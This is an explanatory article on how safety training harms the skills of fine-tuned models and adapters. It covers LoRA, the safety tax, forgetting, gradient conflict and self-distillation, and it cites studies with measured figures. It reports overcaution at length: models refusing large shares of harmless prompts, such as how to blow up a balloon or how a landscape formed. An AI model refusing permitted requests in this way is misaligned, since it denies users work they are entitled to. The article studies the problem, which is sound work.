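# How Safety Training Affects the Other Abilities of Narrowly Fine-Tuned Models and Adapters

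## What does it mean to add safety training to a narrowly fine-tuned component?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or to answer them harmlessly. Developers usually apply it to general-purpose chat models. But many deployed models are specialised, meaning that someone fine-tuned a general model (trained it further, often on a small dataset) to transcribe speech, interpret images or solve mathematics problems. Adding safety training to a specialised model can damage that skill or make the model refuse harmless requests. The damage to the skill is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier ability when it trains on something new. Most published measurements come from open models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a network), so they may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

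### A language model that accepts speech

One example is the Danish speech recogniser that Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) built from four parts in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*. An audio encoder, OpenAI's Whisper, turns a recording into a long sequence of vectors. A projector, in this case a two-layer network, joins every five consecutive vectors into one and converts the result into input the language model can accept. That language model, called the backbone, does the reasoning and writes the output. It is Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small set of extra weights to the backbone. The encoder and the backbone stay frozen, and only the projector and the LoRA are trained. The Danish version was trained on 3,592 clips, about 4.2 hours of speech, compared with 100 hours for the English version.

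The projector and the LoRA are components, meaning parts trained for one narrow purpose. A whole backbone fine-tuned for one added skill, such as mathematics, also counts as a component.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the technique as a cheap substitute for retraining every weight. Take one weight matrix W in the backbone, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. The adapted matrix is

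W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α is a constant that scales the update. A matrix of 4096 by 4096 holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A hold 32,768 each, so the LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original. B starts at zero, which means the adapted model behaves exactly like the original before the first training step, and subtracting the update later restores W. Kolluri and colleagues used rank 8 and α = 16 for Danish because rank 16 overfitted in preliminary runs. Whether so small an update also limits forgetting is a separate matter.

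A LoRA can change a model's behaviour even when the backbone's weights are frozen. An ordinary LoRA acts on every input while it is attached, so one trained on speech also changes how the model responds to typed text. *BLSP-KD* (2024) avoids this problem with a LoRA that is active only on speech tokens (tokens are the units a language model processes, such as words or pieces of words). The software for IBM's Granite-speech, described in *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025), switches the LoRA off whenever a prompt contains no audio, so the original text model answers. Other developers don't use a LoRA. The system in *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) trains only the projector, so the backbone keeps its original abilities, but a projector alone has less capacity to bridge the gap between speech and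 text.

Suppose the developers now want the Danish model to take spoken instructions as well as transcribe, and to refuse harmful instructions. They can keep training the existing LoRA, add a second one, retrain the projector or unfreeze the backbone. Continuing with the existing LoRA is simplest, but it puts Danish transcription most directly at risk because the LoRA's small matrices carry part of that skill. In a comparable case with images, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, froze the vision encoder and the projector and trained only the language model.

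### How safety tuning works

Safety tuning usually takes one of two forms. The simpler is supervised fine-tuning on refusals. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to raise the probability of each token in the refusal, given the request and the preceding tokens. The datasets can be small. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pairs and five passes over them to train 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. With the less compute-intensive of its two datasets, training took about ten minutes on eight data-centre GPUs. The training loss does not measure whether the model can still solve equations or transcribe Danish, so an update that improves the refusals lowers the loss even if it ruins the transcripts.

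Preference training works from pairs of answers to the same request. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), each training example has a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. For safety these might be a refusal and a harmful reply. A frozen copy of the model from before training serves as the reference. For any answer y, let m(y) be its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference. The loss for one pair is

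−log σ(β[m(preferred) − m(dispreferred)])

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the model and its copy are identical, both m values are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers it by making the refusal more likely, relative to the harmful reply, than it was in the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round produce larger updates. The constant β controls how tightly the method holds the model to the reference, with larger values holding it tighter. But the loss only ever compares answers that are in the preference data. If all of those concern harmful requests, the restraint gives Danish transcription little direct protection.

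### What to measure

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Huang and colleagues call this the harmful score and compute it from 1,000 test prompts, using a separate moderation model to judge the answers. A model that refuses everything scores zero, so we also need an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. The best requests for measuring this look dangerous but are harmless. The widely used XSTest set contains 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, alongside 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A Danish equivalent might be a request to transcribe a clip from a crime novel.

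The safety tax measures the cost to other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference between two evaluation scores:

safety tax = score before safety tuning − score after safety tuning

If the Danish model got 80% of words right before safety training and 74% after (invented figures), the tax is 6 points. Speech researchers normally report word error rate, where lower is better, so the sign has to be flipped. A negative tax means that the ability improved. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) set negative values to zero. This matches the everyday sense of a tax, but if scores vary randomly between test runs, the average tax will be positive even if safety training changed nothing. Keeping the negative values is safer for comparing studies. The older name is alignment tax, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded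 Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. Huang and colleagues coined "safety tax" for reasoning models.

The right baseline for a fine-tuned component is the component just before safety training. Comparing against the original backbone hides most of the damage, because it leaves out the loss of skill gained in fine-tuning. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, using the backbone as the baseline would shrink the measured loss in average reasoning accuracy from about 31 points to about 8.

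### Three outcomes behind one number

A six-point drop can have different causes. The Danish model may have lost the ability to recognise certain words. It may recognise them as well as before but refuse to transcribe any clip that mentions violence. Or it may respond to every clip, but with a summary where the test expects a word-for-word transcript. The scoring software marks all of these as errors, but each needs a different fix.

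A low score does not prove that a model has really lost a skill. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got about 96% right, even when it had already finished training on the new people. The retraining had not included those answers, so the model must have kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to the task. Zheng, Cai and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

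Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a stranger pattern. Recall of old facts collapsed, then partly returned while the model trained only on new facts, before a slower, lasting decline. They conclude that accuracy measured at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden. Both results come mainly from tests of recall of invented facts, and speech recognition may behave differently. The recovery test is still easy to apply to speech, by retraining the model briefly on some of the old clips, testing it on others, and measuring how fast accuracy returns.

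An ordinary skill benchmark can miss refusals of harmless requests. Shayegani and colleagues worked with vision-language models that answer with coordinates, such as a box around an object in a picture, and separately measured refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, and skill at locating objects. In one variant of their training mixture for Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate at locating objects rose slightly, from 65.5% to 68.2%, while refusals on a separate set of harmless requests rose from 15.3% to 55.0%.

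Answers in the wrong form cause problems in both kinds of test. A person can understand a plain-text refusal, but it can break software that expects coordinates, so Shayegani and colleagues also trained a version that refuses by returning a dummy box in the expected format. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models, after training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, answered safety questions with a single character or word. Llama Guard, the automatic safety judge, labelled many of these uninformative replies unsafe, which made a loss of capability look like a loss of safety.

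Granite-speech is harder to classify. When Saon and colleagues paired harmful written instructions with audio clips, the model repeated the instructions verbatim and did not carry them out. They take this as evidence that the text model's refusal behaviour survives in speech mode. It looks more like a transcription habit that happened to be harmless, since repeating a request is not refusing it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) documents other ways that fine-tuned models respond to identical prompts, including replies that open with a refusal and then comply. A judge that checks only the first sentence would count those replies as safe.

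### Forgetting runs both ways

Ordinary fine-tuning for a domain can also remove a model's safety behaviour, even when the training set contains nothing harmful, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses the safety behaviour it learned earlier as it learns a new task. They report higher attack success rates in two 7-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code. The Danish recogniser's speech LoRA may likewise have already weakened the backbone's original refusals before any safety tuning.

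Huang and colleagues compared a general model, the reasoning model built from it, and the same reasoning model after safety tuning. Reasoning training raised the harmful score from 16.7% to 60.4%. Training on short, direct refusals then lowered it to 0.8%, but also eliminated much of the model's reasoning accuracy.

Most published studies measure only the first direction, the loss of safety. Nearly all the fine-tuning attacks and defences that Alssum and colleagues review are of this kind, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues complain that this literature often neglects capability. So a method with a good record may have earned it by protecting refusals from new skills, while the Danish developers need to protect a new skill from refusal training. Some evidence suggests their problem is harder. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient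 agent, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%, so refusal took little data to restore, at least in that model. A speech skill that took thousands of clips to learn would probably take more, unless it too turns out to be hidden rather than gone.

Continual learning, the study of training one network on a sequence of tasks, offers four kinds of methods that can protect a narrow skill during safety training or safety behaviour during narrow training. Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new training, much as the speech system in *NAVER LABS System Re-implementation for the IWSLT 2026 Instruction-Following Task* (2026) follows every batch of speech with a batch of text. Regularization penalizes moving weights or outputs far from their earlier values. Gradient projection removes the part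 of each training step that would change chosen earlier abilities. Isolation keeps the new behaviour in separate weights that developers can switch off, as IBM does with the LoRA in Granite-speech.

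## How much ability is lost?

Measured losses range from undetectable to about 31 percentage points. Two experiments, one on vision (2024) and one on mathematical and scientific reasoning (March 2025), showed that the loss could be large. Two other studies from the same period found almost no loss. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the safety data contained and which tests the researchers ran afterwards.

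### Vision first, safety second

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (ICLR 2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) started from LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a text model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Before adding vision, they removed every training example whose text or image an automatic filter flagged as unsafe. They first trained only the projector, on pairs of images and text. They then trained the projector and the whole backbone on instructions about images, with the image encoder frozen.

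The safety data was VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 instructions and answers on 2,000 images that Zong, Bohdal and colleagues introduced in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024). For joint training, Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the second stage. For sequential training, they finished the second stage and then trained on VLGuard alone.

| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B with vision | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average accuracy on images |
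|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3 |
| Joint training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1 |
| Sequential training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3 |

Sequential training nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model refused 183 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, up from 49. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it refused on the grounds that "the image depicts a balloon, which is a potentially dangerous object", although XSTest contains only text. The model seems to have learned the wording of VLGuard's refusals along with the habit of refusing.

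Joint training barely reduced accuracy and added few refusals, but many attacks still succeeded. Attack success fell from 26.2% to 15.8% on SorryBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, but only from 58.1% to 48.6% on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the harmful request. The jointly trained model's average result on images was good, but it still gave harmful answers 39.5% of the time on SIUO, where the picture and the text are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

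Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna 7B, a less cautious backbone than LLaMA-2 Chat. As text models, Vicuna refused 27.3% of the harmless XSTest prompts and LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68.0%. Vicuna's refusal rate was 25.3% with vision and 92.8% after sequential training, which is evidence that sequential training does more than restore a backbone's original caution. Vicuna's average accuracy on images fell from 61.1 to 39.9 after sequential training, but only to 60.9 after joint training.

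### Most of the fall comes from one benchmark

The LLaMA-2 model's average score for understanding images fell by about a third, to 42 (the paper has 42.3 in a table and 42.6 in the text). MME accounts for 88% of the total drop, with accuracy falling from 61.2 to 2.01. Accuracy fell much less on the other two benchmarks, from 65.3 to 60.1 on MMBench and from 67.1 to 64.3 on SEEDBench, and without MME the average goes from 66.2 to 62.2. These smaller losses make it unlikely that the model lost a third of its ability to understand images, or that it lost knowledge from its vision training, as Lee and colleagues suggest it may have.

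The design of MME explains how a score can get so low. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, wrote two questions for each image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, and ended every question with "Please answer yes or no". A model that guessed blindly or always answered yes would get about half of them right. Lee and colleagues parsed each generated answer and counted exact matches, so in practice a model can score 2 only if it hardly ever gives a usable yes or no. If the sequential model was still right 61% of the time when it gave one, only about 3% of its replies were in a form that the scoring accepted.

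So the score probably reflects refusals or answers in the wrong form. There is some evidence for each. The model did refuse harmless questions about pictures. When asked how a landscape of mountain and beach had formed, it replied only that it could not assist. But to explain the score, refusals would have to cover nearly all of MME's 14 subtasks, which include counting objects, naming colours and simple arithmetic. Even on prompts that other researchers had written to provoke refusals, the model refused only 73% of the time. It also kept answering MMBench and SEEDBench, which are also about images.

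VLGuard's answers are full sentences, averaging 37 words for harmless requests and 49 or more for harmful ones. A model fine-tuned on that data might well answer "Is there a dog in this picture?" with a sentence that the parser rejects. MMBench and SEEDBench are multiple-choice tests with four options, and their questions look much less like VLGuard's, which may be why the model kept its earlier answer format on them. This explanation is a guess, but reading a few dozen of the raw replies would show whether it is right.

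MME again showed most of the loss in a milder experiment. Lee and colleagues applied DPO to a vision version of another model, Tulu-2 7B, using preference data about images. Attack success on images fell from 95.4% to 14.0%, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 14.4% to 42.0%. MME fell from 63.2 to 50.2, while MMBench fell one point and SEEDBench rose slightly.

The loss is still real, but training on a few examples of correctly formatted answers might restore a lost answer format, whereas restoring lost vision would take far more training.

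### Refusal training and mathematical reasoning

Huang and colleagues also trained the skill first and safety second. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned all its weights on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions. The first set, DirectRefusal, paired every question with the same short piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The second was a sample of the data that Jiang, Xu and colleagues released in *SafeChain* (2025), in which a reasoning model thinks at length before it gives a safe answer.

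| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After long-reasoning safety data | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The 2024 set of AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40.0% to 13.3% is a drop from twelve correct answers to four. The 43-point fall on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, is much stronger evidence.

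After training on direct refusals, the model did worse on all three tests than the Qwen model it came from. If it had only stopped reasoning at length, its scores should have fallen to roughly Qwen's, so something else also went wrong. Huang and colleagues measured only accuracy and the harmful score, so their results do not distinguish bad mathematics from refusals to do mathematics.

The long-reasoning data reduced ability less, by 7.1 points, or about a third of what reasoning training had added. But it left the model with a harmful score of 30.8%, nearly twice that of the original Qwen.

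Results were similar for two more reasoning models built on the same Qwen backbone and tested on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Training on direct refusals lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by 15.2 points and LIMO's by 14.6. With the long-reasoning data, the DeepSeek model lost only 1.0 point, but its harmful score fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO had the worst result with this data, losing 8.1 points while its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

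### Why two studies found almost no cost

Zong and colleagues claimed "(almost) no cost" for VLGuard, the dataset that Lee and colleagues later used. They tested it on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a vision model with a Vicuna backbone. Fine-tuning on VLGuard alone barely changed the model's average score on two vision tests, from 61.4 to 61.6. But its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 8.8% to 58.4%, much like the rise Lee and colleagues found after sequential training.

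The two papers therefore agree on refusals. They differ on skill largely because they used different tests. Zong and colleagues used ScienceQA, which is multiple choice, and VizWiz, which compares a free-form answer with ten human ones. Neither requires a bare yes or no, as MME does. However, their stable average complicates the explanation that long answers lowered the MME score, since a model that had switched to full sentences everywhere should have lost points on VizWiz too. The problem may be specific to questions phrased like MME's.

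In response to the refusals, Zong and colleagues added 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's original training data. With this mixture, the model answered 80.8% of the harmless prompts, but its refusals of them still more than doubled, from 8.8% to 19.2%. The model was also slightly less safe, complying with 6.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with none after training on VLGuard alone. The claim of "almost no cost" rests on this mixture, which Lee and colleagues did not use in sequential training. The claim is fair for visual skill on those two tests but too generous for the model as a whole.

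They also had more success with joint training than Lee and colleagues did. Their jointly trained 7B model complied with 0.2% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, and with 10.6% when they added a phrase that pushed it to begin by agreeing. Lee and colleagues' jointly trained Vicuna still gave harmful answers to 51.1% of text attacks. WildJailbreak's prompts are disguised and harder, which probably explains most of this gap.

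Refusal rates are especially hard to compare between papers, so a rise within one paper is more informative than the level it reports. Zong and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 Chat 7B answered 68.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which implies that it refused about 32%, but Lee and colleagues report that the same model refused 68.0%. Zong and colleagues searched the answers for set refusal phrases, while Lee and colleagues describe their method as keyword matching in one place and as a check by GPT-4 in another.

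The small loss of ability from training on SafeChain has a different explanation. Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if an automatic judge rated all five answers safe, which left 40,000 examples. More than half of the prompts were harmless. They then fine-tuned two smaller DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for two epochs. They also built a control set that paired the same 40,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that does not write out long reasoning.

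This is the cleanest comparison of the four studies because only the answers differ. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 7B model scored 39.3% before safety training, 39.6% after SafeChain and 14.5% after the GPT-3.5 answers. But the GPT-3.5 answers improved safety more. The share of safe answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 36.4% to 95.2% with them and to 53.4% with SafeChain. The 8B model showed the same pattern. SafeChain preserved the 7B model's coding ability, but nearly half of the model's answers to harmful requests remained unsafe.

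The average score hides the damage in the control. After training on GPT-3.5 answers, the 7B model's average across Jiang and colleagues' six mathematics and programming tests fell only from 53.6 to 52.3, because a 23-point gain on one programming test, HumanEval, offset the collapse on another, LiveCodeBench. The HumanEval score rose by about as much after training on SafeChain. Safety data is unlikely to have taught the model to program, so its original HumanEval score was probably low because of formatting.

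Huang and colleagues dispute the claim that SafeChain doesn't reduce ability, citing the 7.1-point loss in s1.1-32B. But they trained differently from Jiang and colleagues, using 1,000 examples, all harmful requests, for five epochs at five times the learning rate (the size of each training step). Jiang and colleagues' mixture included thousands of harmless prompts with normal answers. The origin of the answers may matter too. Huang and colleagues conjecture that SafeChain did little harm to the DeepSeek model because a closely related DeepSeek model had written it, so the text was already close to what the model would have produced.

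Given these differences, the four studies are consistent. Training on short refusals without ordinary examples produced the largest losses of ability and the safest models. Training on data that resembled the model's normal output reduced ability less, but in the reasoning experiments it also left many more harmful answers. Zong and colleagues' mixture gave the best results, with large safety gains, stable skill and a moderate rise in refusals, though they tested skill on a narrow set of vision tasks.

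### Measurements from 2026

More recent studies mostly report smaller losses. *SAVeR²* (Sun et al.) compared several safety methods on DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models by their average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The table gives the original average and the averages after two of the methods: STAR-1, which fine-tunes on written-out safety reasoning, and Alpha-Align, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

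| Model size | Before safety training | After STAR-1 | After Alpha-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 60.0 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 64.4 |

These losses run from 2 to 9 points, far less than the 31 points from direct refusals. The larger models in this set lost at least as much as the smallest. Other methods in the comparison stayed within about 4 points of the original model. Sun and colleagues' gradient-projection method stayed within 1 point at 7 billion parameters and slightly improved the average at the other two sizes. But all seven safety-trained versions of the 7B model lost between 3.6 and 10.2 points on LiveCodeBench, including the one trained with Sun and colleagues' method, which fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

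Refusal of harmless requests now looks like the larger drawback of safety training. On three sets of harmless prompts, the original 7B model refused an average of 4.7%, the version trained on STAR-1 refused 35.0%, and the version trained on another safety dataset, RealSafe-R1, refused 64.7%. The STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 versions gave safe answers to 94% and 97% of harmful requests, respectively. The SafeChain version refused only 2.0% of the harmless prompts, fewer than the original model, but it gave safe answers to just 59% of harmful requests, compared with 52% before any safety training. Jiang and colleagues' own figures had also suggested that SafeChain has little effect on either safety or other abilities.

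There is little evidence on much larger models. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with their method, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. MMLU may not be sensitive to the damage, since four of the seven safety-trained 7B models lost at least 4 points on LiveCodeBench while their MMLU scores stayed the same or rose.

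## Why does a safety update damage unrelated abilities?

Training on refusal examples adjusts weights that the model also uses for mathematics and Danish speech, even though the examples contain neither. Researchers have proposed four explanations. A safety update may directly counteract another skill, shift the model away from its own way of writing, teach it to cut answers short, or suppress a skill without removing it. More than one explanation can apply to the same model.

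### Gradients that conflict

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the software computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Write g_safe for the gradient of the safety loss, g_skill for the gradient of the loss on some other task, and η for the learning rate. A safety step changes the weights θ by

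Δθ = −η g_safe

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new loss on the other task:

L_skill(θ + Δθ) ≈ L_skill(θ) + ⟨g_skill, Δθ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Substituting the safety step gives

change in L_skill ≈ −η⟨g_skill, g_safe⟩

If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, a safety step raises the loss on the other task, and the skill gets worse. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the skill, and if it is positive, the step improves the skill. For example, suppose a toy model with two weights has g_safe = (3, 1), g_skill = (−2, 1) and η = 0.01. The inner product is −6 + 1 = −5, so one safety step raises the skill loss by 0.05. When the gradients conflict at a given angle, a longer safety gradient does more damage.

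In *SAVeR²*, Sun and colleagues derive the same expression for the safety tax of a single training step. The projection methods covered later are based on this expression. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues start from the same expansion but warn that interference is only one source of the tax. The other sources they list are the choice of data, badly specified objectives, poorly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks.

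The formula misses the common case where a model has trained on a skill until the loss stops falling. g_skill is then close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage from the next safety step. The damage in this case depends on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move away from their best values. Moving a distance s along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by ½cs², so a move of 0.1 raises it by 0.5 where the curvature is 100, but only by 0.0005 where it is 0.1. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that random changes to a well-trained network cause negligible forgetting. Training on a new task can cause about a thousand times more, because its updates tend to fall along the directions of highest curvature.

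Interference is also hard to measure. It is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006, computed over all of a model's weights, even where there was a significant correlation. Two random directions in a space of a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so 0.006 is small but well above chance. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two tasks do not conflict.

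Experiments that change which weights get trained are more informative. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave every attention head a conflict score before any safety training. Attention heads are the small units in each layer that pass information between tokens. They then trained only a quarter of the heads at a time, using the same safety data each time. The table shows the average over two multiple-choice tests and two mathematics tests.

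| Attention heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 | 76.9 | 35.5 |
| All | 36.8 | 49.9 | 26.1 |
| Quarter with the highest conflict scores | 56.0 | 54.8 | 19.3 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 70.5 | 30.9 |
| Quarter with the lowest conflict scores | 61.3 | 73.3 | 32.5 |

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Qwen's score fell from 91.0% to 36.2% when Cai and colleagues trained the high-conflict heads, but only to 83.8% when they trained the low-conflict ones. Training the low-conflict heads also gave slightly better safety scores in Llama and Qwen, though worse ones in Mistral. The location of a safety update matters, at least in Qwen and Mistral, but in Llama, training the high-conflict heads did little more damage than training random ones.

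This only partly supports gradient interference. The conflict score multiplies the disagreement between the gradients by a measure of how much general accuracy changes, relative to refusals, when a head is switched off. The high-scoring heads may have done more damage simply because general skills depend on them, regardless of how much the gradients disagree.

### Text that another model wrote

Most safety datasets contain answers written by people or by other models. Fine-tuning on them makes the target model more likely to use phrasing it rarely produced before, and the change may spread to how it writes out mathematics. This mismatch between the dataset and the model's usual output may also make interference worse, because unfamiliar text tends to produce larger gradients. Under the standard training loss, the push from each token is proportional to one minus the probability the model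 already gave it, so a token with probability 0.01 pushes about ten times as hard as one with probability 0.9.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Their method, DGR, has the target model rewrite the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or includes comments on the rewriting task, DGR keeps the original. Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the reasoning model in Huang and colleagues' main experiment, separately on the original and rewritten data, using the same settings. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests.

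| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe answers, original data | Safe answers, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The paper's 30.2% gain on DirectRefusal is in percentage points, and it brought accuracy to more than two and a half times its level after plain fine-tuning. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern on a slightly different set of tests. Its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original refusals and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones. But rewriting STAR-1 raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, and the 7B model still lost between 9 and 16 points with rewritten data. Either rewriting closes only part of the gap or something else causes the rest of the loss.

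Xie and colleagues also claim that accuracy falls further as the shift grows. They measured the shift by comparing the wording and meaning of the model's answers to mathematics problems before and after safety training. As they raised the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the answers became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, the answers became more similar by most measures and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

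These trends are weaker evidence than the main comparison. Xie and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and the same condition (600 original examples) scored 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other. The measure is also partly circular, because a model that stops solving problems properly will write answers less like its old ones, whatever caused the failure.

Research on reinforcement learning gives the idea broader support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained some copies on fixed example answers and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. When the two groups performed equally well on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning had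 forgotten much less.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models, measured on prompts from the new task. For a single prompt it is

KL = Σ p_old(y) log[p_old(y) / p_new(y)]

where the sum runs over possible answers y. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the new model has almost ruled out answers that the old one favoured. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

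The advantage of reinforcement learning came from on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just produced. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this by removing the penalty for wrong answers, so that the model learned only from its own correct ones, and forgetting stayed low. Adding wrong answers to training on fixed data did not reduce forgetting. Training a model on its own output can only reinforce answers it already sometimes gives. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 40% of its attempts. On-policy training favours the closest fully safe model, which gives those same refusals in the same proportions and drops every other answer. Teaching the model a stock refusal from another dataset requires a larger change.

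This result does not require reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues built a set of fixed labels that kept the KL divergence as low as possible, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. However, none of their tasks was safety training, and they say they do not know why a large KL divergence damages old skills.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, applied on-policy training to safety. Their method, OPSA, uses two copies of a model. A frozen copy receives each request with an extra instruction to refuse if the request is harmful and help if it is harmless. The other copy sees only the request and writes an answer. At every token, training moves that copy's probabilities towards the frozen copy's. Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with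 SafeChain and with the method in *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains the model on a fixed set of safe answers it wrote in advance. All three used prompts from the same source. The averages below cover five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The safety score penalises both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests.

| Safety training | Source of the answers | Safety score | Reasoning and coding |
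|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | Another model | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | The model itself, in advance | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | The model itself, during training | 89.7 | 67.9 |

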